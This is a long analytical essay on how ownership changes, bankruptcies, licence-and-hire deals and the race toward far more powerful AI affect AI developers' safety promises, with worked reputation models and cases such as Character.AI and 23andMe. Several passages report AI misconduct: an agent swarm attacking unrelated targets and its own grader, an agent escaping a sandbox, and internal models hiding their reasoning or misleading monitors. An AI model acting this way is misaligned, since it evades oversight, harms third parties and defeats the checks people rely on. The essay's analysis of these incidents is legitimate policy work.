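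OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer. In January 2024 it had also removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy.

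Google deleted the passages on weapons and surveillance without a change of owners. Hassabis co-wrote a blog post that cited global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. The following month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, several weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

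The table shows how closely each change followed or preceded a change of owner or form.

| Undertaking | What happened to it | Nearest change of owner or form |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Google executives had taken over its role by 2021 | Sale seven years earlier |
| xAI's status as a benefit corporation | Dropped by May 2024 | The same event |
| OpenAI's computing power for safety research | Team dissolved in May 2024 | Recapitalisation 17 months later |
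| Google's limits on weapons and surveillance | Deleted in February 2025 | None at Google; DeepMind's sale 11 years earlier |
| OpenAI's requirements for high-risk models | Made to depend on rivals in April 2025 | Recapitalisation six months later |
| OpenAI's cap on profits | Removed in October 2025 | The same event |
| Anthropic's promise to pause training | Made to depend on rivals in February 2026 | Listing nine months later |

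Three of these changes came within 18 months before a reorganisation or listing. Companies plan such events long in advance, and a developer that expects to need new investors may remove an expensive promise before they arrive. In December 2025, two months before Anthropic revised its policy, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had hired lawyers to prepare for a possible listing. An expected change of owners could therefore have influenced some of these decisions before it happened. The timing fits equally well with ownership having no effect, because fast-growing companies in this industry are nearly always within two years of raising money or reorganising.

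### Ownership, competition or technical progress?

A change of owner or legal form best explains what happened to promises about who would be in charge and who would profit. OpenAI removed its cap on profits because new investors wanted ordinary shares. Once DeepMind's founders had sold the company to Google, they could only keep asking for an independent board. A similar independent laboratory might also have weakened its ethics board, but it wouldn't have needed anyone's permission to keep the board.

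Competition better explains the revisions to promises about testing, release and restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their promises depend on what rivals do, and Google gave competition as a reason for its revisions. These revisions also came close together, at companies with very different owners. NPR reported that Altman, at a *New York Times* event in November 2026, described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing.

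A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise would probably blame its rivals whatever its real reason was. The order of events is somewhat better evidence. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 for refusing to drop its restrictions, and Google announced its classified contract in April. Google may have feared similar treatment or seen a chance to win business. But it might have signed anyway, since it had removed its own restrictions on such work a year earlier.

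Technical progress should lead developers to tighten some promises and loosen others, and some promises did become stricter in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Developers also found that some of the dangers they had named in 2023 were difficult to measure, which is a good reason to rewrite a test but not to make the promise depend on what a rival has released.

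Progress and competition are also hard to separate in other ways. As models become more useful, a pause costs more revenue, and a developer that falls behind for six months may lose more customers than it would have in 2023. The possible harm from a careless release grows too. A developer that fully weighed both the lost revenue and the possible harm might become more cautious, but one that thinks mainly about its own revenue would pay more attention to the lost revenue.

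Competition also drives many changes of ownership. DeepMind's founders wanted computing power, OpenAI created its company to raise money, and Altman had said that a listing was the most likely path because OpenAI needed so much capital. If the race for capital leads a developer to bring in new owners and loosen its promises, the two will tend to happen together even if the new owners never ask for looser promises. A researcher who compared only the developers that changed hands would then blame ownership for some of the effects of competition.

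### A very small sample

All four developers weakened or broke at least one promise, but this is weak evidence that the changes in ownership or legal form were the cause. If three-quarters of AI developers weakened at least one promise over any reasonably long period, whether or not their ownership changed, there would be about a 32 per cent chance that all four did so.

The four cases also aren't independent. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Musk co-founded OpenAI before starting xAI, and Google owns shares in Anthropic. The developers also react to one another, so when one makes its promises conditional, its competitors have more reason to do the same.

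News coverage can also make broken undertakings seem more common than they are, because journalists write about those and seldom report that a developer has carried out the same test for a fifth year. A fair count would list every undertaking that each developer had in force on a given date, including routine ones, and check them all two years later.

Even that would leave too few companies. If a change of ownership raised the chance that a developer weakens a promise from 50 to 75 per cent, a researcher would need nearly 60 developers that changed owner and nearly 60 that did not to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market are too short to count as a test.

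## What happens when an AI developer fails or its people leave?

The four developers that changed owner or legal form were still attracting investors, so their owners had a lot to lose from a scandal. Owners of a company that can barely pay its debts have much less to lose. Shareholders can normally lose only what they invested, and lenders and others with claims on the company bear any further loss.

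In the basic example, a reputation worth 100 deters savings of up to 18. Suppose this reputation is the company's only asset and the company owes 80. If customers leave, the owners lose only 20 and the lenders lose the rest, so the largest saving the reputation deters falls to 0.2 × 0.9 × 20 = 3.6. If the company owes 100 or more, this limit is zero.

Owners in this position may even prefer a gamble that makes the company worth less on average. Suppose a developer owes 95. A careful release of its next model would make the company worth 100. A rushed release has an even chance of making it worth 130 or 40.

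| Who receives the value | Careful release | Rushed release succeeds | Rushed release fails | Rushed release, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 5 | 35 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Lenders | 95 | 95 | 40 | 67.5 |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 40 | 85 |

The owners gain 12.5 on average by rushing, and the lenders lose 27.5. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. If the rushed model also injures people, their claims compete with the lenders' for the remaining 40. Lawsuits can have the same effect as debt, because a developer that already expects to owe more in damages than it is worth has little to lose from one more claim.

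Airlines provide some evidence that money trouble affects care. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable American airlines, especially smaller ones, had more accidents. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) found that airlines' service got worse in financial distress but improved again in bankruptcy. But *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) found that oil and gas companies took fewer risks as they approached distress, particularly when lenders had tight control over them. AI start-ups raise most of their money by selling shares, so they usually owe less, but they also have fewer lenders watching them.

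### Character.AI's deal with Google

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with distinct personalities and talk to them. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Thirty other employees left with them, according to Contrary Research. Much of the money went to Character.AI's shareholders, including the founders, and the company kept the app and its users.

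Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had sexualised conversations with one of its chatbots, had died by suicide that February. His mother filed the first lawsuit in October. The founders were therefore paid after his death, but before most people had heard of it. In the earlier examples, sellers in this position collected the full price.

The timing doesn't show that the founders expected lawsuits, and the companies later settled without admitting liability. But The Information reported that employees at the founders' company had worried before the deal about how the chatbots were affecting children.

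Character.AI also removed romantic chatbots from its homepage before the Google deal and was recommending sexually charged ones again by October, according to TBPN Digest (2025). This fits a seller who cared mainly about how the company looked on the day of the sale. But the account is brief and second-hand, and the company may have had other reasons for both changes.

### Lawsuits, restrictions and bankruptcy

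More families sued, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company describing its measures as "more conservative than our peers".

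A company gambling for resurrection would have kept its teenage users despite the risk, but Character.AI restricted them. It may have done so because it still hoped to survive, or because regulators were investigating and each new case could add to its costs. It did cut quality in other ways. 404 Media reports that it replaced models users liked and filled the app with adverts. Users also disliked the new content filters and age checks.

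Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a complaint the Kentucky Attorney General filed in January 2026. By October it had 12 million, according to a court filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The two figures may count users differently. If the fall is real, distrust could explain part of it, but so could the ban on minors' chats and the unpopular new models. Some users probably left because the company had become more careful.

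Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology.

Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, summarises a *Wired* report that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could avoid the company's legal problems. Two other sources give details that fit this account. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) dates Disney's agreement to receive services from the company to September 18, more than three weeks before the filing. *Disney a trouvé le moyen d'acquérir Character.ai sans hériter des poursuites judiciaires* reports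 that the deal would let Disney hire many of the staff. If the account is right, Disney would be doing much the same as Google did two years earlier, taking technology and people while leaving the app and its liabilities behind.

### What the buyer takes on

Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets free and clear of claims. In such a sale, people with claims against the old company can generally seek payment from the proceeds but not from the buyer. Protecting the buyer in this way raises the price, which helps those people, but it also means the buyer doesn't take on the penalty for what the previous owners did.

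The assets included users' conversations. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it suggested that the company could sell at least some users' chats.

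In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the Character.ai platform and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo 2026) found that the company's standard sale contract contained none of them. In November the company chose an opening bid of $10 million from the one-day-old Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The judge required the company to reveal who was behind the bidder, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

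Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale on November 23. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The proposed terms would have let the buyer disregard the old privacy policy, refuse users' deletion requests, and resell the data. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

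Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The table shows how *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) and the earlier court notice describe the division of the company.

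| Part of the company | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Brand, website, apps and AI models | Smirks and Pangs |
| Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories | Smirks and Pangs |
| Accounts and data of users under 18 | Excluded from the sale to Smirks and Pangs |
| Licence to some technology, and certain legal claims the company holds | Disney, for $20 million |
| Existing claims against the company | The old company, if the court approves the sale on the terms requested |

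The price more than tripled from the opening bid even though the final terms excluded minors' accounts. This suggests protecting minors cost creditors little, although a rival bidder also helped push up the price. The transferred accounts may still include some belonging to children who registered as adults.

The announcement describes the buyer as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the old company. Users would be better protected if the court made specific standards a condition of the sale. The court had not yet decided in early December. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a hearing on December 7 and 8 would determine whether the deals go ahead.

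### How 23andMe's customers got better terms

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held data on about 15 million customers. Hackers had obtained information about nearly seven million of them in 2023. The company also had a problem unrelated to trust. Most people need only one DNA test, so it had few repeat sales to lose.

The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a $256 million bid. 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a nonprofit she led won a second round with $305 million and agreed to new limits on the use of data, as Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reported. A judge approved the sale that June.

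The nonprofit promised to follow the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data, and pass genetic data on in a later sale only if the next owner accepted the same policy. In the first few months of the bankruptcy, about 1.9 million customers had already asked the company to delete their data. Customers who had lost trust could therefore do something to protect themselves if they heard the news.

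Wojcicki's nonprofit paid about $20 per 23andMe customer, while Smirks and Pangs bid about $1.50 for each of Character.AI's American accounts. Genetic data is useful for medical research, so the difference doesn't measure trust. But the 23andMe sale shows that a buyer may accept restrictions and still pay a substantial price. 23andMe's customers also benefited from the involvement of a privacy expert and dozens of states before the sale closed.

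Buyers in bankruptcy can otherwise choose which of the failed company's promises to keep. When Publishers Clearing House, known for its sweepstakes, went bankrupt in 2025, the winning bidder offered $7.1 million in cash and agreed to take on some of its prize obligations, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. The buyer kept using the company's name, but some earlier winners who had been promised payments for life stopped receiving them.

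### Who leaves in a licence-and-hire deal

An AI developer's leaders can leave its promises behind even if it isn't bankrupt. In a licence-and-hire deal, another company pays the start-up a fee and signs its leaders to new employment contracts. The start-up keeps its old obligations and typically uses the fee to pay its investors. The sums in the table for Inflection, Adept and Windsurf come from press reports.

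| Start-up | Who left | Who received money | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Two of three founders and most staff went to Microsoft in March 2024 | The start-up received about $650 million, much of it for investors | The chatbot Pi and a new chief executive |
| Adept | Its chief executive and most staff went to Amazon in June 2024 | The start-up received about $330 million, and investors roughly recovered their money | A small team working on software agents |
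| Windsurf | Its chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others went to Google in July 2025 | Investors and the departing staff shared most of $2.4 billion | A coding tool and about 250 employees |

In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies promised the White House that they would test powerful new models before release, including with outside experts. Eight months later most of Inflection's staff had left, and it soon stopped trying to build the most capable models. It could then keep its promise easily, because it no longer built the models the promise covered. Its former leaders were still subject to similar promises, but only because their new employer, Microsoft, had made them too.

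Pi's users kept their chatbot, though Inflection limited free use that August. Inflection also let them export their conversations, which made leaving easier.

Adept, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion in 2023, had few ordinary consumers, and its main problem was the cost of training models. A licence-and-hire deal can therefore let a developer close an expensive project without breaking any promise to customers.

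Windsurf's remaining staff and customers were lucky that the coding company Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the business within three days of the Google deal. Customers could keep using the product, and Cognition promised that every employee would benefit financially. About three weeks later, Cognition laid off 30 of the employees and offered the others money to leave, so customers could not assume that the same people would keep maintaining the product.

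### Where does the reputation go?

If a reputation follows the founders, they have a reason to be careful until their last day. Suppose a founder is about to leave and has a future career worth 30, which a discovered lapse would destroy. With q = 0.2 and d = 0.9, this risk alone deters the founder from a lapse that would save up to 5.4. The risk disappears if the next employer cares only about technical skill.

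Shazeer's reputation followed him to Google, but it was mainly for technical brilliance. By January 2026 he was co-leading work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, despite the lawsuits over Character.AI. Few Gemini users will know about his connection to Character.AI, so most can't take that company's record into account.

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla publicly criticised Windsurf's founders for leaving their team behind and said he wouldn't work with them again. This could matter to a founder who hopes to raise money for another company. But Khosla objected to how they had treated their staff, and it is much harder for outsiders to work out which executive shortened a safety test than for staff to tell who left.

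If the reputation stays with the company's name, founders can profit from it in an ordinary sale but hardly at all in a licence-and-hire deal. The large company doesn't buy the name, so the share founders recover (k) can be close to zero. Google paid $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.AI but didn't buy the brand. Two years later, a bidder offered just over 1 per cent of that sum for the brand, app, models and adult users together.

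The reputation might also disappear because customers stop trusting the name and don't connect the founders with it. Founders who expect this have no reputational reason to be careful before they leave. Founders with a good record also get no credit for it in their next job.

### Penalties for founders and protection for users

The lawsuit by Setzer's mother named Shazeer and De Freitas personally, so leaving the company didn't protect them from being sued. Since the settlement terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether either of them paid anything. They had already received their share of the Google deal, and both had senior jobs at Google when the companies settled. Any personal penalty was much less visible than the reward, so it does less to deter other founders.

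Wojcicki suffered a larger visible loss. Investors valued 23andMe at about $6 billion at its peak, and the shares she still held became nearly worthless. By keeping them, she remained exposed to the company's failure in a way the Character.AI founders avoided.

After founders left, users depended on other people to protect them. Character.AI restricted minors' use more than a year after its founders had left, and state officials fought over the chat data two years after the departure. Windsurf's customers kept their product because another company wanted it. Even if a court had made a departing founder repay every dollar, a Character.AI user who had confided in a chatbot would still need the next owner to keep those conversations private.

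## Does the prospect of far more powerful AI end the game?

When Character.AI's founders moved to a new employer, the industry carried on much as before. Some leaders of AI developers expect a bigger change. They think AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI, which could put one developer so far ahead that its rivals never catch up. A developer that expects this may behave like an owner who is about to leave, even if its owners plan to stay for decades.

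If the prospect of far more powerful AI does end the game, reputation would fail to keep companies careful when the possible harm is greatest. A company close to building such systems can do far more damage than one that sells ordinary chatbots, and it may think it has fewer years of sales left to protect.

### How a race changes the calculation

In the basic example, reputation deters a permanent owner from taking savings of up to 18. The prospect of far more powerful AI could change any of the terms that determine that figure.

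A developer that expects a decisive lead may believe its income will soon stop depending on outsiders' trust. It might sell something nobody else can make, or use its AI to earn money without selling access. A lapse today wouldn't reduce those later earnings, so they give the developer no reason to be careful. If it sees a 30 per cent chance each year of reaching this point, its incentive to be careful weakens as much as it would under a 30 per cent exit probability.

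A developer that expects to lose has little future profit to protect. Like the indebted company that rushes a release, it may also prefer a gamble to a slow decline.

After a catastrophe, there may be no customers, courts or investors left to punish anyone. The detection probability, q, is the chance that a lapse is discovered by people who can still impose a penalty, so it is zero for a lapse revealed only by a catastrophe that leaves no such people.

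| What the developer expects | Change in the basic example | Largest saving deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | None | 18 |
| A decisive lead | 30% chance each year that its income stops depending on trust | 3.4 |
| Defeat by a rival | Profit halves every year | 1.6 |
| A catastrophe that leaves nobody to punish it | q falls from 0.2 to 0 | 0 |

A race can also make lapses more profitable. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 1,000 in today's money, and cutting a test short raises a developer's chance of winning by two percentage points. The shortcut is then worth 20, enough to tempt even the permanent owner.

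But the prize also gives the developer more to lose. If a lapse became known, investors might stop paying for computing power and staff might leave for rivals. Suppose this would reduce the developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If a lapse takes a year to become known, and the race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in that time, outsiders have a 14 per cent chance of discovering the lapse before the race ends. The expected loss is 28, plus 3.4 in ordinary profits, so the developer does better to run the full test. If a lapse takes three years to become known, the total expected loss falls to about 15, and the developer does better to take the shortcut.

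### What developers say about the stakes

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Amodei warned that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI.

Amodei's second concern was the Hugging Face hack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

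He proposed a plan with three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic is also pursuing recursive self-improvement, the process that worries Mowshowitz. He says the core business plan in the company's prospectus is this process, called "closing the loop", and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will let the evaluators in on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

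OpenAI has a similar goal. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people involved in AI self-improvement.

NPR reported that Altman described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said the moment called for more caution, not less. The uncertainty could matter as much as the rivalry, because a developer that can't see how far its rivals have got may assume they are close behind and overestimate how much it would lose by delaying.

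On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it.

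### What can we infer about motives?

These statements show what developers' leaders say they believe. No developer says in them that it expects to stop needing customers, investors or regulators. Critics have to infer that from the size of the potential gains and the speed of the race between developers.

Anthropic's finances suggest that it will depend on outsiders for years. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. Even with the money from its November share sales, it has less than a third of what it has promised to spend. Most of the rest will have to come from customers, investors or lenders, all of whom could withdraw. But commitments this large also make slow growth dangerous, which increases the pressure to release new models quickly.

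Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it, preparing to list its shares, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. That is more than 400 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A company in this position might want limits that kept its rivals behind.

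However, a limit on progress would also stop the leader from pulling further ahead. A developer that expected to win outright within a year or two would have little reason to propose one, unless it thought nobody would agree. Amodei's proposal is therefore better explained by sincere concern about safety, or a wish to protect a modest lead, than by a plan to escape all outside control.

Some employees are more suspicious. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that researchers and staff feared executives would choose profits over safety. These employees are closer to the decisions than outside critics, but their fear is still a prediction about what other people will do.

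### Models that outsiders never see

More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

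Keeping a model internal clearly helps safety, because criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach. It also gives the developer more time to find problems. But it removes most of the ways outsiders learn how careful the developer is. Customers can't notice failures, independent researchers can't look for weaknesses, and journalists can't try the model. There is also no release date by which people expect the developer to report on its safety tests.

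If internal use lowers the chance of discovering a lapse from 20 to 5 per cent, the largest saving that reputation can deter falls from 18 to 4.5. That saving falls further, to about 0.9, if the developer also believes it has a 30 per cent chance each year of gaining a decisive lead.

Internal use may also make the developer less dependent on customers, because the developer can use the model to speed up its own research or sell what the model produces. A drug company that bought a promising molecule could test it, but the tests would not show how the developer had controlled the model that designed it.

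Outsiders found out about the Hugging Face hack, which Mills attributes to unreleased models, because the models attacked someone else's systems. Such discovery comes only after the harm, and a similar failure that stayed inside the company might never become public. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

That leaves staff and any evaluators inside the company as the main witnesses, and even they may miss a good deal, including dangers they could otherwise warn others about. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it.

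Evaluators with the access Amodei proposed could partly make up for the loss of outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had started working with such evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

### Nobody knows when the race will end

The end-of-game argument is weaker if the date is uncertain, because backward induction needs a known last year.

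Doubt about whether the race will end at all helps even more. Suppose a developer thinks it is equally likely to be in a race with a 30 per cent chance of ending each year or in an ordinary industry that will go on forever. Its limit is the average of 3.4 and 18, or 10.7. If it were sure that the race had a 15 per cent chance of ending each year, its limit would be only 6.5. Doubt gives the higher limit because most of a reputation's value lies in the distant future, which the developer would still have in an ordinary industry.

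Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to take the second possibility seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast AI improves. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. A developer with by far the best model would have to persuade hospitals, regulators and patients to rely on it, and a good safety record should help.

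They also doubt that AI can yet take over AI research. They see a growing gap between how well it does on tasks whose answers are easy to check and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The recent mathematical breakthroughs that Mills describes, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, don't show that AI can do open-ended research, because a proof is much easier to check than a research programme.

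This doesn't directly contradict Amodei, because AI could speed up AI research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still chose the questions. The disagreement is about what happens next. If choosing good questions soon becomes the main obstacle, progress should slow again, but it could accelerate much further if AI learns to choose them too.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed the world, but neither made any one company too powerful for customers and governments to influence.

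Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right, developers act on their own beliefs. Kapoor and colleagues write that many AI chief executives think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will easily overcome such obstacles. A chief executive who wrongly expected a decisive lead within three years would have as weak an incentive to be careful as one who expected it correctly.

### Governments and rivals could still punish a leader

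A developer far ahead of its rivals can still be weaker than a state, because it needs buildings, electricity and chips, and officials can cut off all three. When the US government cracked down on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it showed that it could move quickly against a leading developer. NPR reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, so a developer can be sued even over models it never released.

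But governments also want what the winner would have. OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman made their proposal, notes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that fears a foreign rival may forgive a lapse by its own leading developer. Governments also can't respond to a lapse in an internal model unless someone tells them about it.

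Developers that want to agree on limits need one another's trust, because each will slow down only if it expects the others to do the same. A record of keeping promises is therefore valuable even to a developer that no longer cares about customers. An agreement could also strengthen the ordinary incentive to be careful by making the race last longer. If it reduced the yearly chance of a decisive lead from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, the largest saving that a developer would forgo to protect its reputation would rise from 3.4 to 8.5.

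But the temptation to cheat would be strong. A developer that secretly kept going while its rivals slowed down would gain more ground than it could in an open race, and once it had a decisive lead, it would no longer need their trust. Amodei described his first step, the evaluators, as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Without them, each developer would have to rely on its rivals' records, and several of these companies have already weakened promises because of competition.

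### What if the leaders care about the outcome?

Leaders don't need a reputation to protect in order to be careful if they want to avoid a catastrophe for its own sake. They and their families would be among the victims, whether or not anyone discovered the lapse that caused it.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also said the company had often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission.

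Decisions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence than statements like these. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox (a closed environment for testing), it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. According to Constantin, the company said this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and a company that wants customers' trust has a reason to publicise its sacrifices. Fear of lawsuits could also explain OpenAI's pause.

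Leaders who sincerely care about safety may still take risks if they think a rival would be worse. In his November essay, Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also thinks a leading company has more power to get others to adopt good practices, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

For example, a leader might think that AI will cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10 per cent if their own company wins the race and 20 per cent if the rival wins. With even chances of winning, the overall risk is 15 per cent. A shortcut would raise the risk from the company's own AI to 11 per cent, but improve its chance of winning to 60 per cent. By the leader's estimate, the overall risk would fall to 14.6 per cent, so the leader might feel obliged to take the shortcut. If the rival's leader reasons the same way, both companies take shortcuts, neither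 improves its chance of winning, and the AI is more dangerous whoever wins.

Amodei also described how reputation can work against this pressure. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can improve safety even during a race. But a company could copy only the practices that candidates can see, and it would need fewer recruits if AI took over more of the research.

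### How could we tell which view is right?

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research with better models. If agents start producing work that experts accept, and each new model then arrives sooner than the last, an early end to the race becomes more plausible. If agents keep failing at such work, or if businesses and hospitals take years to adopt each new capability, developers will probably depend on outsiders for much longer.

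Other observations would help show what developers are responding to.

| What to observe | If the end of the race drives decisions | If reputation still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing as a developer's own forecasts of powerful AI get shorter | It does less | It does as much or more |
| Incidents involving internal models | It admits them only after outsiders find out | It reports them promptly |
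| Spending on customer support and outside audits as its lead grows | It cuts both | It maintains both |

None of these is conclusive on its own. A developer might finish its tests sooner because AI has made testing faster, and it might report an incident promptly because the law requires it. Researchers would therefore need to know what the tests covered as well as how long they took.

If Anthropic lost its lead, its behavior could help show whether it had proposed limits out of concern for safety or to protect that lead. If it fell well behind and still supported the limits, Karpf's suspicion would look weaker. If it dropped them, that wouldn't prove its original concern was insincere, because a company that believed it was the most careful might think the world needed it to catch up.

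The hardest case to explain by reputation would be a developer with a large lead and plenty of money that quietly stopped work for six months after finding a danger in an internal model nobody outside knew about. If evaluators later revealed that it had done so without telling customers or asking rivals to stop too, the most likely explanation would be that its leaders cared about the danger itself.

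## Which arrangements could bind the next owner?

When a developer's leaders stop work because they fear the danger, that caution lasts only while they are in charge. Laws, contracts and share structures can preserve some of it under new owners or leaders. How much these arrangements help depends on how much they change incentives and who can undo them.

In the basic example, reputation deters an owner from a lapse that would save up to 6.5 if the owner has a 30 per cent chance of leaving each year and would then recover half the value of an intact reputation. Doubling the chance of discovery raises this limit to 13, while halving the chance of leaving raises it only to 9.9. If the owner could recover 90 per cent of the reputation's value, the limit would be 13.7. A fine of 50 that the owner would still have to pay after leaving adds 9 to the original limit of 6.5. An arrangement can also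 give the decision to people who gain nothing from a lapse.

### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Anthropic separates votes from profits in some of its share classes. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry both votes and a claim on profits. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but generally no vote. Three other classes carry votes but no claim on profits, and belong to the founders, a trust and the employees.

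The founders' single Class F share has 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that each founder keeps a say in that vote even after giving away 98 per cent of their other shares. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the company that holds it for a period of 90 days.

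Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares at the listing and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. At the closing price on November 20, an accident that halved the share price would cost a founder about $10.7 billion before the gift and $2.1 billion after it, but the founder's voting power would be the same in both cases.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's Class T share and uses it to elect most of the board. Anthropic created this class in 2023 and said the trust would choose a majority of directors within four years. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had that right since February 2026, earlier than Anthropic had promised.

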